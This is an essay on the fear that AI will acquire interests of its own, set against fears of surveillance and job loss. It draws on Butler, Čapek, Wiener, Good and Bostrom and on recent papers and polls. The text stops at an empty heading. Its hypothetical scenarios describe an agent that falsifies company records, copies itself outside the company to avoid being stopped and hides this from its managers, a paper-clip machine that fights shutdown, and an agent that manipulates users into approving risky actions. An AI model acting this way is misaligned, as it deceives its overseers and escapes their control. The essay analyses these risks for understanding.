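# The fear of machines with interests of their own: how it differs from fears of surveillance and job loss, and whether it is plausible

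## Three fears about intelligent machines

People fear artificial intelligence (AI) for at least three reasons. They fear that its owners will use it to watch and control everybody else, and that it will take their jobs. Some also fear that machines more capable than any human will pursue goals opposed to humanity's. This last fear is the strangest and probably the hardest to assess, partly because people so often confuse it with the other two.

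The fear of control is a fear of the people who use a machine that works as they intend. Citizens would have reason to fear their interior ministry, for example, if every street camera in the capital fed a program that recognises faces. Within a minute, the ministry could get the names and home addresses of everyone who stood in a certain square on a certain evening, ranked by how likely they are to come back.

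Fiction has depicted the fear of losing jobs to machines for a century. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek (1923) that gave English the word "robot", opens in the head office of a company that manufactures artificial workers. The general manager tells a visitor that his typist and all the clerks in the counting house are robots. Only the managers are still human. A robot costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food, and the business manager expects any factory that does not buy robots to fail.

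Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that works against everyone. Somebody gives a machine far cleverer than any person the goal of producing paper clips. The machine takes over resources that people were using for other things. When people try to stop it, it fights them, because stopping would mean fewer paper clips, and it probably wins because it is cleverer. The ministry in the first picture and the factories that buy robots get what they wanted, but the owner of the paper-clip machine loses along with everybody else.

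### Agents, tools and superintelligence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many steps, with little or no human approval of each one. A tool AI answers, predicts or recommends, and leaves every action to a person. The standard example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one, and lets the driver decide whether to take it. The example comes from the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky, whom the essayist Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

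Karnofsky illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data. The tool then shows the user a summary of the calculation, while the agent carries out the action. Since only the last step differs, the same software can often run either way. A route planner with control of the steering wheel, for example, is an agent. The distinction can also blur when people act on a tool's output. Gwern points out that so many drivers follow their phones' directions that route planners already change the traffic they are supposed to describe.

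Autonomy means acting without step-by-step human direction, regardless of whose ends the action serves. A driverless taxi is autonomous even though it goes where the passenger asked. Some writers also use the word to mean having goals of one's own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals, though he allows that these may only be subgoals of something a human asked for. Brookings, arguing nearly the opposite case, calls AI models "tools, not autonomous beings with their own goals and purposes". That claim concerns where a machine's purposes come from, and it could be true of an agent that works for a week without asking for instructions. Using autonomy only in the first sense keeps the question of whether a machine can act without direction separate from the question of where its goals come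 from.

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive work. (Bostrom's definition is somewhat stricter, requiring a system that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually every domain of interest.) An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Such a loss could happen even if people lived on in comfort, with machines looking after them, but no longer had any say in what happened to them. The earliest well-known version of the third fear is a fear of this outcome.

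### From Butler's letter to the statement of 2023

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published less than four years before, to clocks and steam engines. Butler argued that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves and act by themselves, and that this power would do for machines what intellect has done for humans. He predicted that over the ages humans would become the inferior race and would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

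Butler expected the machines to treat people well, as a sensible farmer treats cattle, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. "Our interests are inseparable from theirs," he wrote. But he saw that this argument holds only until machines can build and maintain other machines. He thought this might well happen, since people would want it and work towards it. He then reversed his position in the letter and called for the destruction of every machine of every sort, adding that if this was no longer possible, human servitude had already begun.

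Some of this reads as a joke, and it is hard to tell how much of it Butler meant. But according to Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, he later embraced the position publicly and expanded it in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a society whose citizens destroyed all machines invented in the previous 300 years.

The third fear takes its familiar, violent form in *R.U.R.*, but the play covers the other two first, starting with job loss. The company's builder objects that workers throughout the world will be unemployed. The general manager agrees, but promises that within ten years goods will be practically free and nobody will need to work. By the second act, ten years later, American workmen have risen against the robots and smashed them, other people have armed the robots against the workmen, and governments have bought robots as soldiers. In Madrid,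 robot infantry fire on a crowd. This is force rather than surveillance, but it raises much the same worry about a government whose instruments never refuse an order. Up to this point the robots have mostly followed orders. Then a robot called Radius announces that he wants no master and wants "to be master over people", and a robot organisation orders its members to kill all mankind and to spare the factories and railways.

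Čapek's characters disagree about what caused the robots' revolt. In the first act the visitor, Helena, asks why the company does not give its robots souls. The engineer replies that it is "not in our interest", and the business manager adds that it would raise the cost of production. Years later the company's physiologist confesses that he secretly altered a few hundred robots, chiefly their "irritability", and Helena says that she asked him to. He thinks this explains the revolt. The business manager calculates that there is one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, and thinks the alteration made no difference. He blames the sheer number of robots, which he attributes to customer demand: "It's the demand that controls the output." The physiologist therefore believes that somebody has to give a machine a will of its own, deliberately or at least by meddling, while the business manager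 believes that ordinary buyers' growing demand for a useful product is enough.

By 1960 some machines could learn, in modest ways. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued, like Butler and against the common view, that a machine can produce something its makers did not put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that paused from time to time to review past games, calculated which weighting of factors in the game correlated best with winning, and continued with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had supplied the factors and the learning method but not the winning strategy.

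The best-known remark in the article is about slavery. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent, in order to be helpful, but also subservient. Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated duller Roman masters. He argued that as machines operate at a higher level, the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer.

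Wiener's comparison of the machine to a slave seems weak on its own. A Greek philosopher had wishes of his own before a Roman bought him, but a machine may have none, and then intelligence would give it no reason to disobey. Wiener's second argument does not depend on this comparison. Some machines act so fast that people cannot intervene after starting them, so people need to be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire. Otherwise, the machine may do harm without rebelling. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine that learns strategy from war games may win on points in a way that destroys the nation.

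Wiener also took the fear of job loss seriously, but he treated it as separate from these concerns. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, he described unemployment from automation as a problem that was no longer conjecture.

Butler and Wiener lacked a reason to think that machines might quickly pull far ahead of people. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, supplied one. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that once a machine is good enough at design, people can set it to designing a better machine, and an "explosion" will follow. He thought the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

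The fuller version came six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. The argument shows that each improvement could lead to another, but not how quickly. If each generation of machines is much harder to design than the one before, the explosion could take a very long time.

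Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes a passage in which Good thought it more probable than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century, which it did not. Good also changed his mind about whether to hope for it. His 1965 paper opens by stating that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

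Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed these scattered remarks into a book-length argument. Besides the paper clips, it considers the precaution of confining a very capable machine to answering questions. In Gwern's summary of the difficulties, such a machine might steer its users towards easy questions, or control the world as the simplest way to predict it. Even if the confinement works, the machine's owners can still misuse the answers, which is the first fear again. In the same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking and several AI researchers drew the distinction in a sentence that Brookings quotes, saying that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can.

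The third fear reached the front pages on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems, but nobody from Meta's leadership. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed.

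The list is good evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence for the third fear, because the sentence leaves out how extinction would happen. Someone who expects terrorists to use AI to make a plague could have signed it as readily as someone who expects the machines to turn on people.

As of December 2026, all this has become a practical matter. Companies sell AI agents to the public, and agents do much of the programming at the laboratories building the next generation of AI. In February, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, found that agents could not yet act alone for long enough to escape human control. But it added that the length of time they can act alone is "lengthening rapidly", according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

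Three questions determine whether the third fear should be taken as seriously as the other two. What dangers would a machine with interests of its own add to those of a surveillance state and job loss? Can such a machine exist? Why would anyone make one if its owner stands to lose as much as everyone else?

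## How a rogue agent differs from a surveillance state or a lost job

A machine has interests of its own if it makes choices based on lasting goals that its makers and users did not choose or would not endorse. A rogue agent is an AI agent that pursues such interests against the will of the people responsible for it. Three machines show how the harm a rogue agent could do differs from the harm done by surveillance and job loss.

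A police force connects a city's cameras to a face-recognition program and uses it to find everyone who attended a banned march. A retailer replaces the 400 people who pick orders in a warehouse with robots. A freight company gives an AI agent control of its accounts, contracts and computers and tells it to cut costs, but the agent has instead acquired the goal of making the recorded costs low. It falsifies the records, copies itself to computers outside the company so that nobody can interrupt it, and hides all this from the managers. Police forces and retailers already use machines much like the first two, while the freight agent is an invented example.

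| Question | Police camera network | Automated warehouse | Rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purpose does the harm serve? | The police's or the government's | The retailer's and its customers' | Only the agent's |
| Would it vanish if every owner meant well? | Mostly, though the program would still make mistakes | No, because competition would still push owners to automate | No |
| Would the owner want to switch the machine off, and could they? | They could but do not want to | They could but do not want to | They would want to but might be unable to |
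| Do some people lose to others, or does everyone lose? | Citizens lose to those in power | Workers lose, while owners and customers gain | Everyone loses, if the agent is powerful enough |
| What would cure it? | Courts, elections, limits on what police may record | New jobs, income support, taxes on the gains | Machines that reliably have the intended goals, a dependable way to stop them, or a decision not to build them |

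The rogue agent differs most clearly from the other machines in whether the people running it would want to switch it off. The police chief and the retailer leave their machines on because the machines serve their purposes. The freight company's managers would switch theirs off at once if they knew what it was doing. But they may never find out, and even if they do, its copies elsewhere will keep running.

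The other questions separate the cases less clearly. A retailer that kept all 400 pickers out of kindness would have higher costs than its competitors and might have to close, so good intentions would not save the jobs for long. In this respect job loss is more like the rogue agent than like surveillance. An agent that drains one freight company's bank account mainly harms that company and its creditors, but the third fear is about agents so capable that nobody can contain the damage.

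The distinction matters because it changes whom people have to deal with. Marchers can sue the police or vote out the government, and warehouse workers can strike or bargain for severance pay. In both cases, a human opponent could give them what they want. The owner of a rogue agent wants it stopped, as its victims do, but cannot stop it.

### Disasters without a rogue agent

An AI disaster can be enormous without a rogue agent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which AI might cause human extinction. In one, AI systems pursue goals that go against human interests. In the other, people cause the disaster, either by accident or through misuse, where they use an AI system as they intend to and that use does harm. To illustrate how easily AI could be misused, the paper cites a 2022 demonstration in which researchers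 showed that an AI system for designing medicines could instead generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones.

That system was a tool. It produced a list of molecules, and a person would still have had to make and release them. If a terrorist group used a similar tool to design a germ and killed most of humanity, the disaster would be as bad as anything people fear from a rogue agent. But the tool would still belong in the same category as the camera network, because the disaster would serve the terrorists' purpose, it would not happen if everyone meant well, and the tool would stop when its users stopped.

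Accidents are harder to classify. Suppose a program that reads radar data mistakes a flock of geese for incoming missiles, and a well-meaning general believes the warning and launches a nuclear strike. The war harms everyone and serves nobody's purpose, as in the third fear, but the radar program does nothing to prevent its own repair. An engineer who had found the fault a week earlier could have fixed it, whereas a rogue agent may conceal the fault and obstruct the engineer.

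In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power using AI systems in place of the soldiers, police and officials it would otherwise need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order, overthrow the government or stand aside while others do so. This dependence on people has limited tyranny so far, and obedient machines would remove that limit. They could also make the coup permanent by predicting protests and breaking them up before they grow.

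A coup of this kind is the largest-scale version of the first fear. The machines do exactly what their owners intend, and the owners don't want to switch them off. Such a coup could still be an existential catastrophe if nearly all of humanity permanently lost its say over the future.

The coup also shows that addressing one fear can worsen another. A machine that always obeys its owner cannot go rogue, but it would help its owner carry out a coup. Makers could build machines that refuse to take part in one. Such a machine would not be a rogue agent, because its makers designed it to refuse.

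Plotters who used machines to take over a country would also risk losing it to the machines. They would have to give the machines real power, and they would have few loyal people left to keep watch over them. If the machines turned out to have interests of their own, they would already have most of the power they needed to take control themselves.

### Losing control without a villain

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a catastrophe they call disempowerment, in which humanity loses the ability to decide what happens to it. They argue that this could happen slowly, through ordinary decisions by companies, governments and consumers, without a plotter or a rogue agent.

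Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting, striking and boycotting, but they think it matters more that these systems need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn wages, and can pay for it because somebody values the customer's own work.

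If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, workers no longer receive most of the money. People then have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits also has less reason to educate its citizens and listen to them than one that depends on their taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. In culture, an ideology that ruins its followers has been limited by its need for living followers. That limit disappears if AI systems can invent ideologies and spread them to one another.

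People might try to use one of these systems to repair another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, while companies used their growing wealth to influence it. In the milder version of the outcome, people stay comfortable and the economy booms, but their influence over it shrinks. In the worse version, machines outbid them for land and energy until they can no longer afford to live.

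Gradual loss of control starts like job loss and ends like a machine takeover, so the answers to the five questions are mixed. Somebody benefits each time a machine replaces a person, but the end result serves nobody's purpose. Good intentions do not prevent it, because companies and countries that keep people in charge fall behind those that do not. Each owner could switch off its own machines but does not want to, and one company's restraint would change very little. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and stresses that no single agent or defining event causes it.

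The usual remedies do not work well either. Punishing misuse does little when nobody is misusing AI, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough. They propose measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and making democratic processes faster and sturdier. But they expect companies and countries to evade any burdensome limit, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

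The argument about the economy seems stronger than the argument about the state. Norway has drawn large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive when the state depends somewhat less on its citizens. It is only a partial test, however, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to another weakness in accounts of gradual disempowerment, which rely on the assumption, stated or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption. If AI stalled while people still did a large part of the work, much of the disempowerment would stall too.

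*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks, a distinction that is easy to confuse with the one between rogue agents and other dangers. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

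Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Mass surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and fabricated news and videos have destroyed public trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

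Surveillance and job loss both contribute to this collapse, so together they could produce an existential catastrophe without any rogue agent. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, needs no crash and could continue through years of record growth. Kasirzadeh's distinction concerns how the damage unfolds and leaves open whose purpose it serves. For example, a rogue agent could work for decades, and people with obedient machines could carry out a coup in a single night.

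An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but the world recovered from it, so it gives little support to the idea that a collapse would be permanent.

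The distinction still helps in deciding what to do. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, the paper recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could bring down many banks at once.

### How the fears connect

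The three fears are distinct, but the same machines may cause all three. A rogue agent confined to one computer in a laboratory could do little. The agents with access to payrolls, power grids and police databases will be the ones people installed to save wages or to watch other people. If one of these agents went rogue, it would already have the access it needed.

Job loss is also connected to the third fear. Swoboda and colleagues discuss an argument by Blake Richards and others that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need people to supply its energy, make its chips and build its data centres. Samuel Butler expected that machines would one day rule over people but treat them well, for much the same reason. Richards and the others point out that a machine could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which they consider far off. If they are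 right, this dependence gives humanity some protection for now, but the protection shrinks a little with each job that machines take over.

Surveillance could also help a rogue agent. If the agent gained control of a camera network that a government can use to find dissidents, it could use the network to find engineers who were trying to shut it down. Kulveit and colleagues add that there may be too much AI labour, working too fast, for people to supervise closely. Companies that insist on strict supervision may also lose business to those that do not.

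Some precautions would therefore protect against several of these dangers at once. A law that kept human officers in command of police and weapons would make repression, coups and machine takeovers harder. Other precautions could ease one fear but add to another. For example, governments might need to monitor closely who is training the most powerful AI systems, and people who fear surveillance would have reason to dislike that.

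Specialists still often treat the fears as rivals. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, asked them to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that the pressing danger was unethical corporations, not an evil AI. Another thought the misconception was that the risk comes from rogue AI rather than slow harm to society. Such answers underlie two popular arguments that the fear of rogue AI deserves little attention.

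### Is the real problem human weakness?

The first argument starts from the fact that people design, sell, regulate and use AI. If the machines do harm, somebody must have been careless, ignorant, greedy or malicious. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty and reconstruct it as follows:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only where there is human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
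3. Therefore, people can reduce the risk by reducing those frailties.
4. People have good reasons to reduce them anyway, whether or not AI threatens human existence.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or a takeover by AI.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on such scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise because AI researchers work all over the world, and several of them might each do something reasonable that is dangerous only in combination. A defender could reply that failing to notice the combination is itself a human frailty. But by that standard, every harm from any technology comes from human frailty if one traces the decisions back far enough, and the premise is no longer useful for understanding AI.

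They also doubt the fifth premise. People have to know which human frailties matter before they can reduce them, and finding out may require studying closely how an AI takeover could happen. An engineer who has never considered that an agent might hide its mistakes would not think to check for this. And even if work on human weakness were worthwhile for other reasons, people could do it and study AI takeover at the same time.

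There are two further reasons to doubt that humanity can rely on becoming wiser. First, if a superintelligence is dangerous at all, people may get only one chance to handle it correctly. Second, leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. This suggests that human judgement is a poor safeguard on its own.

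No rogue agent will exist unless people build one, but they could do so through limited knowledge rather than bad intentions. A ministry that abuses its cameras could stop if it wanted to, while the owner of a rogue agent may mean well and still not know how to give a machine the right goal.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The second argument grants that a takeover by AI might be worth worrying about one day, but objects to talking about it now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from 2023 that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this Distraction Argument from two premises:

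1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI does today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

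For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose to $25.2 billion, almost eight times its 2022 level, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. AI executives are prominent in the debate, but so are executives in debates about most other industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers of their products.

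Swoboda and colleagues find less support for the claims about companies and politicians. When its image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. That year the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar current problems, and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise in its strong form, since attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want to spend money on cleaning training data, which someone worried about rogue agents may think does nothing about the larger danger.

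These replies show that the Distraction Argument lacks evidence, but they don't show that it is false. The examples are also a few years old. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. Fears of losing control may therefore compete with other concerns for politicians' time more than they did in 2024.

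The evidence about ordinary readers is better. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items from real news in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

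The headlines about existential threats slightly raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, though the 0.12-point increase was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

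One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction, this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, which was also not significant. In all groups of that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

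Hoes and Gilardi therefore provide fairly good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care less about bias, misinformation or job loss. But participants answered soon after reading a single set of headlines, and years of exposure might have a different effect. The experiments also did not test whether funders, editors or regulators have neglected present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the opposing view that influential policy agendas can draw attention away from documented harms. The Distraction Argument is more plausible about institutions than about newspaper readers, but it is still unclear whether it is true of institutions.

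### What the public fears

Polls from 2026 also suggest that people can hold more than one of these fears at once. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the survey, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54 percent of Republicans also said "too fast".

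The same survey asked adults to rate possible priorities for the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and Ortutay and Sanders report that about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half rated innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competition with China. Since people could rate every priority highly, the results do not show which danger they would tackle first, but they give no sign that concern about control has replaced concern about jobs.

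Wording makes a large difference in such polls. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys of American opinion for the website Our World in Data. In one by the Pew Research Center, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Roser notes that when a survey offers a middle answer, many people take it and fewer report a positive view. Still, negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

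AP-NORC's question about keeping AI "under human control" comes closest to the third fear, but its wording is broad. That goal probably appeals both to people who fear a rogue superintelligence and to people who just want a human to decide whether they get a loan.

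## What it means for a machine to have interests of its own

A rogue agent needs interests of its own, and some philosophers deny that a machine can have any. Their view is hard to assess because "interests of its own" covers several things that usually go together in animals. A dog digging for a bone alone in a garden has a goal. Nobody is directing it, and nobody chose to make it like bones. Its life can go well or badly for it, and it almost certainly feels hunger and pleasure. A machine might have some of these features and lack others.

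The phrase has at least five meanings:

- Acting unsupervised. A dishwasher does this from the moment somebody presses the button until the plates are clean.
- Having a goal. An autopilot steers a course and returns to it after a gust of wind.
- Having a final goal that nobody chose. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For someone who works overtime to buy a boat, earning money is an instrumental goal and sailing may be a final one.
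- Having welfare interests. Things can be good or bad for the entity itself. Rust is bad for a car's owner, but hunger is bad for the dog.
- Being conscious. The entity has experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red.

### Levels of autonomy

A machine's designers partly determine how closely people supervise it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

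1. The user is an operator, who plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request.
2. The user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks between them. The user can take over the agent's tasks at any time.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, but regularly asks for advice and preferences.
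4. The user is an approver. The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. The user is an observer. The agent delivers the finished report by itself, and the user can only read its activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

The same software could work at any of these levels, so the essay treats autonomy as a design decision separate from how capable the agent is.

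A machine can be highly autonomous and have none of the other four features, or at most a very simple goal. The essay describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs all day in the background of an application and does huge numbers of sums without supervision. But its user chose the task, no sum is good or bad for it, and there is no reason to think it feels anything.

Conversely, an agent that needs its user's approval for every important step could still have a goal that the user would hate. The essay discusses how a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended, might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

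Measuring autonomy would not reveal such a goal. The essay proposes a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing help from a person or another AI system, until it reaches a certain score. The less help it needs, the higher its autonomy level. An agent that only pretends to serve its owner could get the same result as one that does serve its owner.

### The argument that machines cannot have interests

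The philosopher Alva Noë states the main objection in NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*. He thinks the big problem for AI is autonomy, in the sense of having ends of one's own, rather than intelligence. Even the smartest computers are people's tools, he writes, and "their intentions are our intentions". A driverless car intends to avoid an obstacle only in the sense that its designers built it to do so. In contrast, even the most primitive organism at least seems to have its own interests, such as light, food and survival.

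Noë was responding to an interview with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who accepted that a takeover is a real risk but thought people had misunderstood it. Dennett saw the danger as people depending too much on machines, not machines ruling over them. Noë finds this fear realistic. If the power grid failed, people would be back in the 19th century without the skills that helped their ancestors thrive there.

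Noë's view suggests the following argument against the fear of rogue agents:

1. Only living things have ends of their own.
2. A machine's ends are therefore the ends of the people who make and use it.
3. Nothing can be humanity's opponent unless it has ends of its own.

The conclusion is that no machine can be humanity's opponent. Anyone who seems to be fighting a machine is really fighting other people.

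*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) sets out the older theory behind the first two premises. Aristotle held that natural things contain the source of their own characteristic changes. An oak grows, feeds itself and produces more oaks because that is what it is to be an oak. A bed is different. Its wood burns by nature, but nothing in the wood tends towards giving people somewhere to sleep. The carpenter imposes that function, and the people who use the bed sustain it. Fourie thinks that AI systems are like the bed. Silicon conducts electricity by its nature, but goals such as earning a high score in training or serving users come from outside.

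A modern version comes from enactivism, which holds that minds arise from the activity by which living bodies sustain themselves. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply this view to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They call a language model "a library-that-talks" and conclude that it is not an autonomous agent, because it is not the product of its own activity and "does not generate its own norms or goals".

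The difference between oaks and beds is real. A bacterium falls apart if it doesn't feed, so food is good for it in a way that electricity is not good for a laptop. This may well be the right account of welfare interests. But the argument also requires that a machine whose ends come from people will carry out people's wishes, and that doesn't follow. A machine could get all its ends from people and still do things that none of them want.

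Fourie accepts this, using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. If someone decides to build a house, bricks and beams become necessary, whether or not that person has thought about them. If developers train a system to plan far ahead and then use it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary for its task even though nobody told it to. Fourie adds that nothing inside an artefact confines it to its intended function. Unlike a horse, which cannot become a cow, an artefact can go against its makers' intentions while working exactly as its actual structure dictates. Fourie concludes that people should expect such goals and manage them, for example by limiting how far ahead a system plans, rather than treat them as bugs to remove.

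The comparison with a bed also fails because people make AI systems differently. A carpenter shapes the wood directly, but AI developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training process adjusts it to earn more. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) notes that the resulting agent may not adopt the reward as its goal. For example, if developers reward a robot for finding the way out of a maze, and every exit they use in training has a green sign, the robot may learn to look for green signs instead, a goal that nobody chose.

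In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) argue that an agent's goals don't have to come from outside. They agree that people still specify most AI systems' goals. But humans and other animals change their final goals as well as their plans, and Chai and Railton suggest that this is because an agent adapts worse to new circumstances when more of its responses are fixed in advance. If so, developers who want flexible machines may have to let them form more of their own goals.

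This argument shows why such a machine might be useful, but it doesn't show that one exists. Chai and Railton's best example of a machine that gained from independence is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and played better as its developers removed human input. It found strategies that nobody had given it, as Norbert Wiener's checkers program did in a simpler way. But its developers chose its final goal, which was to win.

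### Can something without a mind have a goal?

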